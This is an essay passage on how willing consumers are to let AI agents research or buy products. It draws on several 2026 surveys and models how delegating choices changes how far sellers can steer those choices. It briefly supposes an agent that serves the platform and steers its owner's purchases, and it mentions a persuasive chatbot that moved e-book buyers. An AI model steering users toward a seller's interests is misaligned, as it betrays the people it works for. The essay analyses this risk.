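People are more willing to let AI research purchases than make them. In Visa's *2026 Global Digital Shopping Index Agentic Edition*, 48% of online shoppers had used AI to research their latest purchase. While 56% would let an agent search for and compare products, fewer than 40% would give it access to their saved payment details. PYMNTS's *48% of Online Shoppers Now Use AI Before Buying*, which appears to describe the same survey, gives a sample of 5,241 consumers.

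Fewer people say they would hand over the whole decision. Gartner's *Survey Finds Consumers Want AI Shopping Help, But Not AI Purchase Decisions* (2026) reports that at most 11% of 322 Americans would let AI make purchase decisions, even for low-stakes goods such as household supplies. Chain Store Age reports that 9% of respondents to a survey by the consulting firm Accenture would let an agent shop and pay on its own. In the same survey, 32% would let it make the final choice within set limits, provided that they made the payment themselves.

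Younger Americans seem much more willing to let AI agents shop for them. According to Practical Ecommerce's *Shoppers Want AI Help, Not Control*, the research firm Ipsos found in February 2026 that 27% of Americans born between 1997 and 2012 would let an agent choose and buy without approval, compared with 4% of those born between 1965 and 1980.

Most of these questions are about what people would allow, so they may be a poor guide to what people do. Salvi and colleagues cite an estimate that about 23% of American consumers made an AI-assisted purchase in December 2025, but this includes people who only took advice. For now, most agents probably screen options or give advice, which leaves the person's final choice open to steering.

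A simple average shows how much this matters:

*overall steerability = share delegated × agent's steerability + share kept × person's steerability*

Suppose a steerer can move a person's choices by 20 points but their agent's choices by only 5. If the agent makes 10% of the choices, overall steerability falls from 20 points to 18.5. If it makes 60%, steerability falls to 11. But if the agent serves the platform and moves choices by 40 points, about as far as the persuasive chatbot moved e-book buyers, delegating 60% of choices raises steerability to 32.

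### When delegation only moves the target

Delegation should lower steerability most when the person can state exactly what they want, such as the lowest total price for a particular washing machine, and a loyal agent can check whether an offer meets that request. The seller then has to offer a lower price and gains nothing by timing its discounts. The agent also needs the authority to complete the purchase through a route the seller can't easily block.

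Choices between similar products are harder to protect. The options don't differ in any important way, so a badge or a place in the top row can decide which one the agent buys. The agent could avoid this by choosing at random among options that meet the person's needs equally well, but it would first have to identify them, which is difficult when tastes matter and sellers write the descriptions.

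An agent can also preserve the effects of earlier steering. If it learns what its owner likes from years of purchases, it will treat habits that a shop created as the owner's own preferences. It may then keep buying the shop's products long after the shop has stopped trying to steer anyone.
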